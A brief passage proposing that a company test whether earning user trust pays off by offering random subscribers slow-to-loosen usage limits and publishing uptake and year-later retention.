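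A company that believes earning users' trust is profitable could test this by offering a random group of subscribers usage limits that take a day to loosen. It could then publish how many set a limit, how many kept it, and whether they were still subscribing a year later.
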